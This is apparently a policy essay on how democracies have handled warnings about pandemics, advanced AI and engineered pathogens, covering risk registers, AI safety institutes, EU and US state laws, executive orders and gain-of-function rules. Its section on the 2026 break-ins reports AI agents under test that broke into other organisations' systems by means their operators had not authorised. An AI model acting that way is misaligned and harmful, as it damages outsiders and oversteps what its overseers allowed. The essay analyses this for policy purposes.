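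The UK government accepted much of the criticism. In its June 2025 progress report, it agreed that emergencies affecting the whole of society need stronger central direction, and said it had given the Cabinet Office that role (UK Government, 2025). It ran a national pandemic exercise, Pegasus, in the autumn of 2025. Mengesha and colleagues report that in 2026 officials assessed all 23 of the country's emergency response capabilities and, for the first time, had a team look for weaknesses in the results.

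The register's pandemic entry has also changed, from influenza in the 2017 edition to "disease X", an unknown pathogen. Officials kept the assumption that up to half the population would fall ill, but the guide warns that the true figure could be higher or lower. The new entry corrects the most obvious mistake of 2017, but it cannot show whether the next set of lessons will reach hospitals and laboratories, which the lessons of Cygnus failed to reach.

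### Did preparedness scores predict anything?

In October 2019, the Global Health Security Index scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The United States came first and Britain second. By the end of the first wave of Covid-19, Britain had the highest cumulative excess mortality in Europe, meaning deaths above the number expected in a normal year. New Zealand ranked 35th and had very few deaths in the first two years of the pandemic.

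The COVID-19 National Preparedness Collaborators made a larger comparison in *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (2022), covering 177 countries and territories up to September 2021. They too found that preparedness scores had no meaningful association with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Countries where people trusted the government and one another had fewer infections.

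The comparison is difficult because rich countries tend to have high scores, older populations and more complete death counts. Ledesma and colleagues tried to correct for this in a 2023 study in *BMJ Global Health* by using estimates of excess deaths and adjusting for age. They found that countries with higher scores had lower mortality. Some of the researchers had helped to produce the index, but their adjustments address a problem in the earlier work. Together, the studies suggest that laboratories and trained staff help, while a high rank is a poor guide to whether a particular government will use them in time.

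New Zealand did well against COVID-19 without having foreseen the right disease. *Anticipatory Governance for Preventing and Mitigating Catastrophic and Existential Risks* (Boyd and Wilson, 2021) reports that the country's pandemic plan also concentrated on influenza, and that decision makers had not considered the measures that proved most effective: closing the border and quarantining arrivals in managed facilities. They improvised, and closing the border was practical because New Zealand is an island country. A government can therefore recover from a poor forecast if it acts quickly enough, but improvising would help less in a disaster that unfolds in hours.

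### How unusual is Britain?

In 2019, researchers at the University of Cambridge said that few countries were trying to understand global catastrophic risks, and offered governments 59 ways to do better. They judged Britain to be ahead of its peers in assessing national risks. Their announcement gives no count of countries, so it is better evidence of specialists' opinion than of how many governments were studying these risks. Covid-19 soon showed that being ahead in assessing risks did little to guarantee that a country would cope well with one.

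Existential Crunch's *What could go wrong?*, part of a running literature review on societal collapse, later compared national risk assessments from five rich democracies: Switzerland, Britain, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Canada. All five covered climate change and pandemics. Switzerland's was the most thorough, also covering AI, asteroids, geomagnetic storms and supervolcanoes. The Dutch, New Zealand and Canadian assessments covered less. But coverage of a risk can be very slight. Boyd and Wilson found that the British register they examined in 2021 mentioned AI once in passing, and included nuclear attack but not nuclear winter, the global cooling and loss of harvests that could follow a nuclear war.

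Secrecy makes other risk assessments hard to judge. New Zealand's risk register apparently contained 42 risks, but the government did not publish it. Outsiders could find the error in Britain's coronavirus estimate because Britain had published it, and Hilton gives the government credit for that.

The United States took up the subject later, through the 2022 act that led to RAND's assessment. RAND concluded that global catastrophic risk had been increasing and would probably keep increasing over the next decade. It considered pandemics from natural outbreaks, accidents and deliberate release. Like the British government, RAND emphasised AI's effect on other risks, describing it mainly as something that could amplify dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. But it also gave AI its own chapter and took seriously the possibility that people might lose control over their own future.

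Besides analysis, the act required the Department of Homeland Security to add to federal emergency plans a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe, and then to test it in an exercise. In March 2025, 17 years after Britain first published a national risk register, President Trump separately ordered officials to develop one for the United States, with a focus on threats to infrastructure. The order is an early step, and Britain's experience shows that much can go wrong afterward.

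### Warnings that came to nothing

After a disaster, it is easy to find people who predicted it. A fair assessment of governments must also count the warnings that proved wrong, because preparing for disasters that don't happen costs money and sometimes injures people.

The best-known collection of past warnings is the European Environment Agency's *Late Lessons from Early Warnings*. The first volume, in 2001, had 14 case studies, including asbestos, benzene and "mad cow" disease. The second, in 2013, added 20 more. In case after case, scientists or doctors had evidence of harm years or decades before governments did enough about it.

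For the second volume, Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner looked for the opposite mistake, in which governments regulated a danger that turned out to be absent or trivial. They examined 88 cases that critics had called false alarms and confirmed only four: the 1976 swine flu scare in the United States, the sweetener saccharin, food irradiation and southern corn leaf blight. They concluded that in most of the others the danger was real, the science was still unsettled, or no government had imposed the regulation critics complained about.

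The swine flu case shows that a false alarm can do harm. After an outbreak among soldiers at Fort Dix in New Jersey, the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a pandemic that never came. It stopped the programme after some recipients developed Guillain–Barré syndrome, a nerve disorder that can cause paralysis. Officials had seen a possible danger and acted quickly, as critics of the response to Covid-19 wanted governments to do.

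Four out of 88 is about 5%, but this does not mean that 95% of warnings are correct. Hansen and Tickner started with published accusations, so their list was unlikely to include warnings that no government acted on and everybody forgot. The agency's case studies have the reverse bias, since its editors chose subjects mostly because harm had followed. If scientists issued 1,000 warnings and 50 proved right, a book about those 50 would describe only correct warnings that were ignored, and its readers would not learn that the other 950 were wrong.

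The only way to find the true rate is to record warnings before anyone knows the outcome and then follow every one. A published risk register comes close to this. If officials gave 20 unrelated risks a 10% chance each over five years, about two should happen. Repeated results of none or ten would show that the estimates were poor. But no such record could establish the odds of an event that has never happened. Some warnings also prevent the harm they describe. Before 2000, companies and governments spent heavily to fix computers that could not handle the new date. Little went wrong, and people have argued since about whether the danger was exaggerated or the repairs worked.

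### Not seeing, misreading or not acting

Governments with serious risk assessments do not usually seem to miss catastrophic risks entirely. Britain had ranked a pandemic as its top risk for twelve years, but it planned for the wrong kind, which severely limited its testing and its options for slowing the spread. Predicting the right virus would not have been enough, because the Cygnus exercise had shown that the country was unready even for the disease it expected, and the government left much of that weakness in place. The more basic problem was therefore the failure to act on what officials already knew, and the narrow scenario made it worse.

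That judgement rests heavily on one well-investigated disaster, of a kind already familiar from history. AI gives less reason for confidence in official foresight. Governments have named it as a risk, but the British government's list of its most significant emergencies has no scenario for losing control of an AI system.

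## How have democracies responded to warnings about AI?

The British government published a warning about advanced AI in 2014, in a volume of evidence from outside experts that accompanied its Chief Scientific Adviser's annual report. In one chapter, *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (Beckstead and Ord, 2014), two Oxford researchers argued that engineered pathogens, advanced AI and geoengineering (deliberately altering the climate) might threaten humanity's survival in the coming decades.

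### A cheap request in 2014

Beckstead and Ord admitted that they had little evidence on AI. They discussed a 2012 survey of the 100 most-cited AI researchers, only 29 of whom answered. The median respondent gave a 10% chance that by 2024 machines would be able to do most human jobs at least as well as a typical person, a 50% chance that they would by 2050, and an 8% chance of an "extremely bad" result for humanity. Beckstead and Ord warned readers not to take these numbers at face value, since people who build AI have no special skill in forecasting its effects on society. They also described a 2009 panel of about 20 leading researchers who doubted that an intelligence explosion or a large-scale loss of control was likely.

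Neither source could rule the danger out, so both recommended further research and said the government should include long-term AI risk in its horizon scanning, the routine search for emerging problems. This would have cost very little. They also predicted that it might not happen because the burden of regulation would fall on a few companies and officials, while the benefits would be thinly spread and mostly invisible.

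The volume carried a notice that its contents were not government policy. The British government did not say that it took seriously the long-term risk from general AI with the wrong aims until its National AI Strategy of 2021, seven years later. Ministers did not fund a team to study that risk until 2023. AI had changed so much in the meantime that the chapter probably deserves little credit for either step.

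A White House report from October 2016, *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligent AI should have "little impact on current policy". It argued that the best way to prepare for a speculative danger was to fix the safety, security and privacy problems in existing systems and to fund basic research. It also recommended that the government track progress towards major AI milestones.

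That judgement was defensible in a year when the most famous AI system played the board game Go. But it depended on somebody noticing when circumstances changed, and the United States took another seven years to create an institute to test frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models of their time).

### Five months in 2023

Governments moved much faster after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Its signatories included Hinton, Bengio, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

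Five months later, President Biden signed an executive order on AI. It used a Cold War law on defence production to make companies report their training plans and safety test results for models that used more than 10^26 computing operations. Two days after that, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. There, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, declared that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. During the summit, Britain and the United States announced the first AI safety institutes, public bodies that test frontier AI and study its risks.

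The statement probably gets too much credit for this. Britain had promised £100 million in April, a month before the statement appeared, for an AI taskforce that later became the British institute. The argument that AI might cause extinction had changed little since 2014, but millions of people had now used a system that wrote fluent prose, and the executives who sold such systems were calling them dangerous.

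The Bletchley declaration was not binding, but President Biden's executive order imposed duties on companies. The Department of Commerce began to collect information under the order and had proposed, but not finalized, a rule requiring regular reports when President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. Trump could end the duties without Congress because Congress had never written them into law. The law firm Linklaters interprets the revocation as a sign that the new administration wanted lighter regulation.

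### Institutes that can test a model but not stop it

The British institute, renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025, is the best funded of its kind. It had about £66 million a year by 2025 and more than 100 technical staff. Congress allowed the American institute up to $10 million in the 2024 budget, roughly an eighth of the British figure. The European Commission planned about 140 staff for its AI Office, with a starting budget of about €46.5 million. Many of these staff work on research and industrial policy, and a smaller group works on the safety of frontier models.

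The Trump administration kept the American institute and renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In May 2026 it signed testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to the announcement by its parent agency, NIST (*CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*), CAISI had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, some on unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can find out what the model itself can do. Edwards (2026) reports in *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies* that evaluators from several agencies take part and that some of the work can happen in classified settings.

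Governments have used these arrangements often, but the agreements are voluntary, and neither CAISI nor the British institute has the legal power to delay a release. NIST lists "voluntary product improvements" among the agreements' aims, but the number of evaluations does not measure how often they led a company to change a model.

Britain's Labour Party promised before the 2024 election to impose binding rules on the handful of companies that develop the most powerful AI models, but two years into office it had not introduced a bill to do so. In September 2026, a journalist asked the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, about a former Anthropic employee's warning that AI could kill everybody. Narayan conceded part of the case for a bill, calling testing "good but clearly insufficient" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to ‘harden and build defenses’*). But he found the extinction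 argument weak, saying that it took severe "logical loops" to turn models' disobedience into a threat to human existence, and that he was much more focused on cyber attacks.

### The European Union can fine and withdraw

The EU has gone further than any other democratic authority. Its AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 operations poses "systemic risk", meaning a risk of large-scale harm to health, safety, security or society. The developer must test for such risks and reduce them, protect the model from theft, and report serious incidents. These duties began in August 2025.

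Since 2 August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these rules. It can demand documents, test a model itself, order a company to restrict the model or take it off the European market, and fine the company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover. Models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission has had these powers for four months, which is much too short a time to show whether it would withdraw a popular American model against the wishes of the American government.

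Meanwhile, the EU has postponed the same act's rules for "high-risk" uses, such as software that screens job applicants. An amendment in July moved their start date from August 2026 to December 2027 and delayed the rules for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, by a year to August 2028. The technical standards companies needed to comply were not ready. The delay leaves the rules for frontier models in place, so it is only weak evidence that the EU has lost interest in catastrophic risk.

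### American states and the dispute over who may regulate

California's law on frontier AI developers took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts the heaviest duties on companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk, defined as the risk that a model contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. They must also report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation. Because that is less than 0.2% of annual revenue for any company subject to the full duties, the law depends mainly on publicity and whistleblowers.

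New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act sets a shorter deadline of 72 hours for reporting incidents and assigns supervision to a new office within the state's financial regulator. It takes effect on 1 January 2027, so it has not yet been tested. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* expects laws in these two states and in Illinois, Colorado and Texas to set the minimum standard for companies across the country. The five states' laws cover different subjects. Colorado's best-known AI law, for example, is about discrimination by algorithms.

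The federal government has tried to stop some state AI laws. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill sponsored by Doug Fiefia, a member of the president's own party. According to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026), the bill resembled California's law and had cleared a House committee without dissent, but it died in the Senate. Fiefia then won a primary against a sitting senator by 69.5% to 30.5%. The bill evidently did not ruin his political career, though one local election does not settle anything about AI. The Justice Department also joined a lawsuit by xAI against Colorado's law, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

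Congress has debated whether to replace state AI laws with a federal law. In June, Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan sponsored a bipartisan House draft that would have suspended some state AI laws for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports a safety group's complaint that the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. A letter opposing such a freeze was signed by 203 state lawmakers from 42 states. Obernolte and Trahan also sponsored the FRONTIER Act, which would bar states from imposing their own requirements for risk transparency, audits and incident reports. Trahan proposed in November that stricter state laws should remain in force.

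Senate negotiators went further in September with a draft that would have imposed a legal duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and overridden state laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). Two days later, Everett and Gold (2026) judged in *Congress’ AI safety window is closing* that Congress had almost no chance of acting before the November elections, and Congress did not act before then.

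The Democrats then won both chambers. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) gives them at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate. Since Trump can veto bills until January 2029, a binding federal law on frontier AI needs either his consent or the votes of many Republicans.

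### Washington's voluntary system

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview did more to change the Trump administration's position on AI rules than a decade of argument had. In April 2026 the model found thousands of unknown security flaws in major operating systems and web browsers. Officials who had spent a year removing AI rules began to discuss whether the government should examine such models before release. An early draft of the resulting order would have made this mandatory, and a later one asked for access 90 days before release, according to Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models*. The final order asks for 30 days, which Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* attributes to a compromise between officials worried about national security and officials opposed to regulation.

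Trump signed the order on 2 June, about two months after Mythos appeared. Under its text in the Federal Register, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), agencies build a classified test of a model's ability to carry out cyber attacks. A developer may ask whether a model in development crosses the threshold, and the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides. If it does, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Under a separate clause, nothing in this part of the order authorises mandatory licensing or a requirement to get permission before release.

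The order binds agencies but not developers, and its threshold covers only cyber capability. A model that is very good at deceiving its operators, or at helping someone design a pathogen, could still not meet that threshold.

Nobody outside the government can easily judge how well the system works. It was ready by its 1 August deadline, but the White House would not disclose what it contained, who had seen it or when companies would begin to use it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). Later that month the NSA's deputy director said the agency wanted access to "all" AI models, but he did not say which companies were taking part (DiMolfetta, 2026, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says*).

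Keeping the test secret makes sense, because publishing a test of hacking skill would help attackers and let developers train for it. There is much less reason to hide the list of participants. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian research group, warned that a government with a say over early access could use that power against companies it disliked. He had some reason to worry, since the Defense Department had already labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk, and the company was suing to remove the label.

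### The break-ins of 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. OpenAI and Anthropic both reported that some of their agents had got into other organisations' computers, and more incidents followed at OpenAI. Unlike the earlier warnings, these were real events, with companies as victims. They fell well short of a catastrophe, but the agents pursued tasks by means their operators had not authorised, a kind of failure that researchers had discussed for years.

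Several official measures existed before July, but few of them fitted what happened:

- The June order dealt with access before release, and agencies were still designing the procedure when the agents broke out during a company's own tests. Its section on crime is aimed at people who use AI to break into computers, whereas here nobody had asked the agents to attack outsiders.
- California already required incident reports. But its law counts a loss of control as a critical incident only if somebody is killed or injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, if this clearly raises the risk of a catastrophe. A break-in that hurt nobody might not qualify.
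- The EU's duty to report serious incidents had applied for almost a year, but the Commission could not enforce it until August.

Most of the official response came after the July incident. By 5 August the White House was working with companies on safety measures that it kept secret, and *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) quotes lawmakers who called its strategy "ad-hoc". On 29 September, about eleven weeks after the incident, Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord. The signatories agreed to work with independent auditors and, in a pledge that addresses the July incident, to try to ensure that their tools do not "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (Hindustan Times, *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force*).

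Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to AFP's *Trump names national intelligence chief* (2026), but it is not legally binding. AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) notes that it leaves room for later regulation but relies mainly on voluntary steps, such as internal and external audits. Auditors can report a serious fault to the company, but the accord gives no official the power to halt the work.

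On 4 October Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a federal task force on AI led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the president's preferred name for AI. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* says the task force has 120 days to report on risks, opportunities and the role of the federal government, which puts the deadline around the start of February 2027. STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026), citing Reuters, adds that the task force will examine how companies report AI breaches and how the government could respond better with its existing powers.

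A month later the Justice Department announced its own task force. Its founding memorandum focuses on foreign states, criminals and companies that misuse AI, according to National Law Review's *The Implications of DOJ’s New Super Intelligence Task Force*. This leaves open who is responsible when an AI agent breaks the law without being instructed to. A draft bill from Trahan would make the developer liable if the same conduct would be unlawful for a person. Democratic committee leaders in the House have asked, but not required, five companies to report safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours.

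Like the United States, many other countries are badly prepared for such incidents. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (World Internet Conference, 2026), by a China-based group with international contributors, examined arrangements in 24 countries up to 31 August 2026. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable systems for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The assessment used public information, so it would miss secret arrangements like the American one. But if companies don't know where to report an incident, their country can hardly learn from it.

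### Would earlier rules have been better?

It is reasonable to argue that governments were right to wait. The median expert in the 2012 survey estimated a 50% chance of human-level machines by 2050, and the 2009 panel thought the radical scenarios were unlikely. A legislature writing detailed rules in 2014 would have been regulating systems that nobody had designed yet.

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. The proposal sorted systems by use, such as hiring or policing, and had no specific rules for general-purpose models. ChatGPT appeared 19 months later, and lawmakers had to add a new part to the act for the technology that now worried them most. Thresholds measured in computing operations may also become outdated, because developers find ways to get more capability out of the same amount of computing. California's governor made a related argument when he vetoed a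 stricter bill in 2024, saying that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public false confidence while smaller ones became just as dangerous.

Trump mainly argues that a slowdown would help Chinese companies. He also holds that ordinary law enforcement can deal with people who misuse AI. Clayton told *The Wall Street Journal* that not being first "increases the identified and unidentified risks", especially from adversaries. Whether he is right depends on the source of the danger, because a lead offers some protection against a hostile state having better AI, but the leading country will be the first to face any danger from systems that their own makers cannot control.

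Other critics think governments have picked the wrong risk. The World Internet Conference report puts crime, false information and failures of critical systems ahead of catastrophic risks, whose triggers remain poorly understood. TechTarget argues that governments react quickly to threats that look like familiar security problems but neglect unfairness, job losses and the concentration of power.

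TechTarget also describes a survey, led by the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in which 272 experts judged that 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk had more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results if current trends continue. The survey defined a catastrophe as at least a million deaths, $100 billion in economic losses or comparable harm. Hurricane Katrina cost about $100 billion, so a respondent could expect a catastrophe by this definition without expecting mass death. The survey shows widespread concern among experts but gives little indication of how likely they think extinction is.

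These arguments are strongest against detailed rules and limits on development, especially in the years before 2022, but much weaker against horizon scanning, incident reporting or a small team of government testers. Those measures cost little and would have been useful under almost any forecast, and Beckstead and Ord asked only for measures of that kind. Governments could have set up a reporting system in 2020 without predicting ChatGPT, and by July 2026 they would have had six years of experience running it.

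### Did governments "even contemplate" the risk?

Democratic governments had considered warnings about AI before *Plurality* came out in 2024, contrary to the complaint the book relays. The White House considered superintelligence in 2016 and gave reasons for setting it aside. Britain acknowledged the risk in 2021, and 28 governments signed a declaration about catastrophic harm in 2023. Trump is clearly aware of the warnings, since he calls them a hoax.

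The charge that governments do not plan is closer to the truth, although it fits some better than others. The EU and California have binding rules, and New York's are about to begin. At national level, Britain and the United States rely on what companies agree to. The record also suggests that governments respond faster to events than to arguments. Researchers' arguments took seven to nine years to produce a visible official response in Britain, while the White House responded two months after Mythos and less than three months after the Hugging Face break-in. That is quick for a government, but reacting to events works only for dangers that first appear in a form people can survive.

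Elections may now push in the same direction. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) cites a November exit poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their choice for Congress. However, the question did not separate AI from data centres, which have drawn opposition over electricity bills and demand for power. Voters also passed more than 40 local and state measures to restrict data centres. A candidate could therefore satisfy many of these voters without doing anything about the risk of a model escaping control.

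Even the strongest powers now in force would not fully cover that emergency. The European Commission can order a company to take a model off the market, but the order would not stop a copy already running on somebody else's computers.

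## How have democracies responded to warnings about engineered pathogens?

The first warnings to democratic governments about engineered organisms came from the researchers who were learning to make them, forty years before Beckstead and Ord's chapter on AI. In July 1974 a committee led by the biochemist Paul Berg published a letter asking scientists everywhere to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA (DNA joined from different organisms). Berg had already put off one of his own experiments after a colleague objected to moving genes from a tumour virus into bacteria related to those in the human gut.

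### Asilomar and the first rules

About 140 scientists met in February 1975 at the Asilomar conference centre on the California coast. They agreed to resume most of the work with precautions matched to its estimated risk, but not to do the most dangerous experiments. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main public funder of American biomedical research, turned their recommendations into guidelines in June 1976, less than two years after Berg's letter and without anyone having fallen ill.

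Conditions were unusually favourable to restraint. The people asking for it were those whose own work it would limit, few laboratories could do the work, and there was hardly any industry to object. The organisers also kept biological weapons off the agenda, while the Soviet Union was secretly expanding its programme.

The guidelines bound only institutions that took NIH money, and bills to extend them to private companies failed in Congress. Britain used its workplace safety law instead. From 1978 it required any laboratory, public or private, to notify the authorities before carrying out genetic manipulation.

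The accidents that people feared did not happen, and NIH began to relax its guidelines in 1978. Asilomar may have been a false alarm, or the precautions may have prevented accidents. Either way, the delay of about two years and the rules that followed, which officials loosened as evidence came in, did much less harm than the swine flu vaccinations of 1976.

### The anthrax letters

The United States first tightened its law on dangerous pathogens after a man with ties to white supremacists obtained plague bacteria by mail from a supplier of laboratory cultures in 1995. The next year Congress ordered controls on transfers of such pathogens, but laboratories that only kept them did not have to register.

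In September and October 2001 somebody posted anthrax spores to news organisations and two US senators, killing five people and making 17 others ill. Congress responded within weeks by restricting who could possess the most dangerous agents, and in June 2002 it required every laboratory that held them, public or private, to register. Breaking these rules can be a crime. The Asilomar warning had not led to an American law that bound private laboratories.

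It also led to a large increase in federal spending on civilian biodefence. Researchers at the Center for Biosecurity in Pittsburgh counted less than $1 billion in 2001, about $4 billion in 2002 and nearly $8 billion in 2005. The 2005 figure is partly an effect of accounting, because it includes about $2.5 billion of the $5.6 billion that Project BioShield had to spend over ten years. Congress created BioShield to give companies a buyer for vaccines and drugs that had no ordinary market.

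The US government spent some of the money on protection against another attack like the anthrax letters of 2001. From 2003 it placed air samplers in more than 30 cities under the BioWatch programme. By 2014 the samplers had raised 149 alarms, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor, and officials linked none of them to an attack. *The New York Times* reported in 2021 that anthrax vaccine had taken nearly half the national stockpile's annual budget for most of the previous decade.

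The FBI concluded that the 2001 anthrax letters came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist at the US Army's biodefence laboratory, who killed himself before he could be tried. A National Academies review later found that the scientific evidence alone did not prove the case. If the FBI was right, the government responded to an attack from within its biodefence programme by expanding such programmes. The GAO found that the number of registered laboratories at the second-highest level of containment rose from 415 in 2004 to 1,362 in 2008. The new laboratories could help to develop treatments, but they also gave more people access to dangerous agents and added places where an accident could happen.

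### Bird flu and the long argument over gain-of-function research

The gain-of-function research that worries governments makes a pathogen more dangerous or more transmissible. In 2011 two groups, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had modified H5N1 bird flu to spread through the air between ferrets, which are often used to study human influenza. More than half of the people known to have caught H5N1 had died. Critics feared an accident or someone copying the work, while supporters argued that scientists could learn from the work which changes to look for in wild viruses.

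In 2011, an American advisory board asked two journals to leave out important details from papers on making H5N1 bird flu spread between ferrets. It changed its mind in March 2012 after seeing revised versions, and both papers appeared in full. The US government issued an oversight policy for such research the same month, and the Dutch government made Ron Fouchier, who led one of the studies, obtain an export licence before he published. NIH had helped to pay for both projects. Officials should have weighed the risk before the grants were made, but the warning that led to the argument over publication and the new policy came after the work was done.

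Funding for the research continued until a series of accidents in the summer of 2014. Dozens of workers at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) may have been exposed to live anthrax, one of the agency's laboratories sent out a flu sample contaminated with H5N1, and Food and Drug Administration staff found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storeroom on the NIH campus. No one fell ill. That October, citing the accidents, the White House paused funding for new work that might make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous.

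The pause ended in December 2017, when the health department began to review proposals case by case. Its review committee saw only a handful of projects after that, because it depended on funding agencies to refer them. A stricter policy followed in May 2024, after Covid-19 had revived the argument. The new policy combined two systems of review and was due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. Universities had prepared for it, but on 5 May President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days.

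A suspected accident prompted this order. Many of its supporters believe that Covid-19 escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan that had received American money. Investigators have neither proved nor ruled out such an escape. The order suspended federal funding for the research pending a new policy, but the government missed the deadline for that policy. Bryce Nickels, a geneticist who had reviewed drafts as an NIH contractor, told Reason (2025) that he saw no practical reason for the delay. The new policy came out on 28 July 2026, almost eleven months late.

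### What the 2026 funding ban covers

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research. The definition covers work that could make a biological agent more harmful, more transmissible or better able to evade vaccines and treatments, if the result could seriously damage society. An independent board reviews proposals that might meet this definition and should normally give its advice within 90 days.

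Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, notes that earlier oversight relied on a limited list of pathogens, whereas the new policy looks at the possible consequences of the research. This approach can cover a new organism that no list would include, but it is also vaguer. Scientists must declare whether their own proposals qualify, and an institution can lose its federal life sciences funding for up to five years over a false declaration. Some scientists may abandon useful vaccine work to be safe, while others may convince themselves that the definition does not apply. The board can check up to a quarter of the "no" declarations each year.

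The system is still incomplete in late 2026 because agencies have until January 2027 to finish their guidance. Laboratories without federal money are only "strongly encouraged" to follow equivalent procedures. A footnote in the policy states that stopping all such research would require a new statute. The policy also does not generally prohibit designing a dangerous agent on a computer, although officials will monitor that field.

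The EU and Britain base their approach on laboratory safety law, which requires anyone who works with genetically modified microorganisms in a contained facility to assess the risk and, in most cases, notify the authorities. This law covers private laboratories that the American ban does not. But its rules mainly govern how to do the work safely, and do not settle whether some experiments are too dangerous to do at all.

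### Mirror life, a warning with no accident behind it

In December 2024, 38 scientists, including the Nobel laureates Jack Szostak and Greg Winter, warned in *Science* that nobody should make "mirror" bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in known organisms. Known organisms build their proteins from left-handed amino acids and their DNA from right-handed sugars, and a mirror bacterium would do the reverse. Immune systems, and many of the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check, recognise microbes partly by the shape of their molecules. A mirror bacterium might escape them all and spread through people, animals and plants.

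The argument rests on inference because no mirror organism exists, and the scientists thought that making one was at least a decade away. Some of them had been working towards it, including Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota, who gave up her research on mirror cells. As at Asilomar, some of the people asking for restraint stood to lose from it.

UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide precautionary moratorium in 2025. The American policy of July 2026 barred federal agencies from funding the creation of mirror organisms. It came 19 months after the warning, with no attack, accident or working prototype to prompt it. British ministers, by comparison, took seven years to acknowledge the long-term danger from AI.

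The decision was also easy, because no company sells anything that depends on mirror bacteria and the ban is one sentence in a footnote to a policy that officials were writing for other reasons. It binds only people and institutions that take federal money, so a privately funded American laboratory could try to make a mirror bacterium without breaking it. General European and British rules on modified microorganisms might cover mirror bacteria, but nobody wrote them with mirror bacteria in mind.

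### How much does AI help somebody without training?

In 2023 Rocco Casagrande, a scientist and former UN weapons inspector, carried a sealed container into the office building beside the White House. RAND recounts that it held a dozen test tubes of ingredients that could cause a deadly pandemic if assembled properly, and that an AI chatbot had given him the recipe. This was an effective way to brief officials but weak evidence about the danger from amateurs, because Casagrande was already an expert and had not assembled the ingredients.

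A randomised trial by Active Site, a research organisation, provides better evidence. Active Site gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt a series of tasks similar to those needed to produce a virus. About half could use AI models from mid-2025 as well as the internet, and the rest could use only the internet. In results published in 2026, 5.2% of the AI group completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with 6.6% of the internet-only group.

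These percentages represent four people out of 77 and five out of 76. With so few successes, the figures are compatible with AI having nearly doubled the success rate or sharply reduced it. On one basic task, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others, a difference that narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The researchers then combined the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.6.

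SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and RAND later studied the participants' conversations with the models. According to a summary of their analysis in Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*, the models often gave incorrect advice. A lack of practical laboratory skill, which can't be learned from a screen, was therefore probably not the only reason both groups did poorly. This makes the trial less reassuring, since newer models may make fewer mistakes. The trial also cannot show how AI affects the work of trained biologists, who need less help and might use it better.

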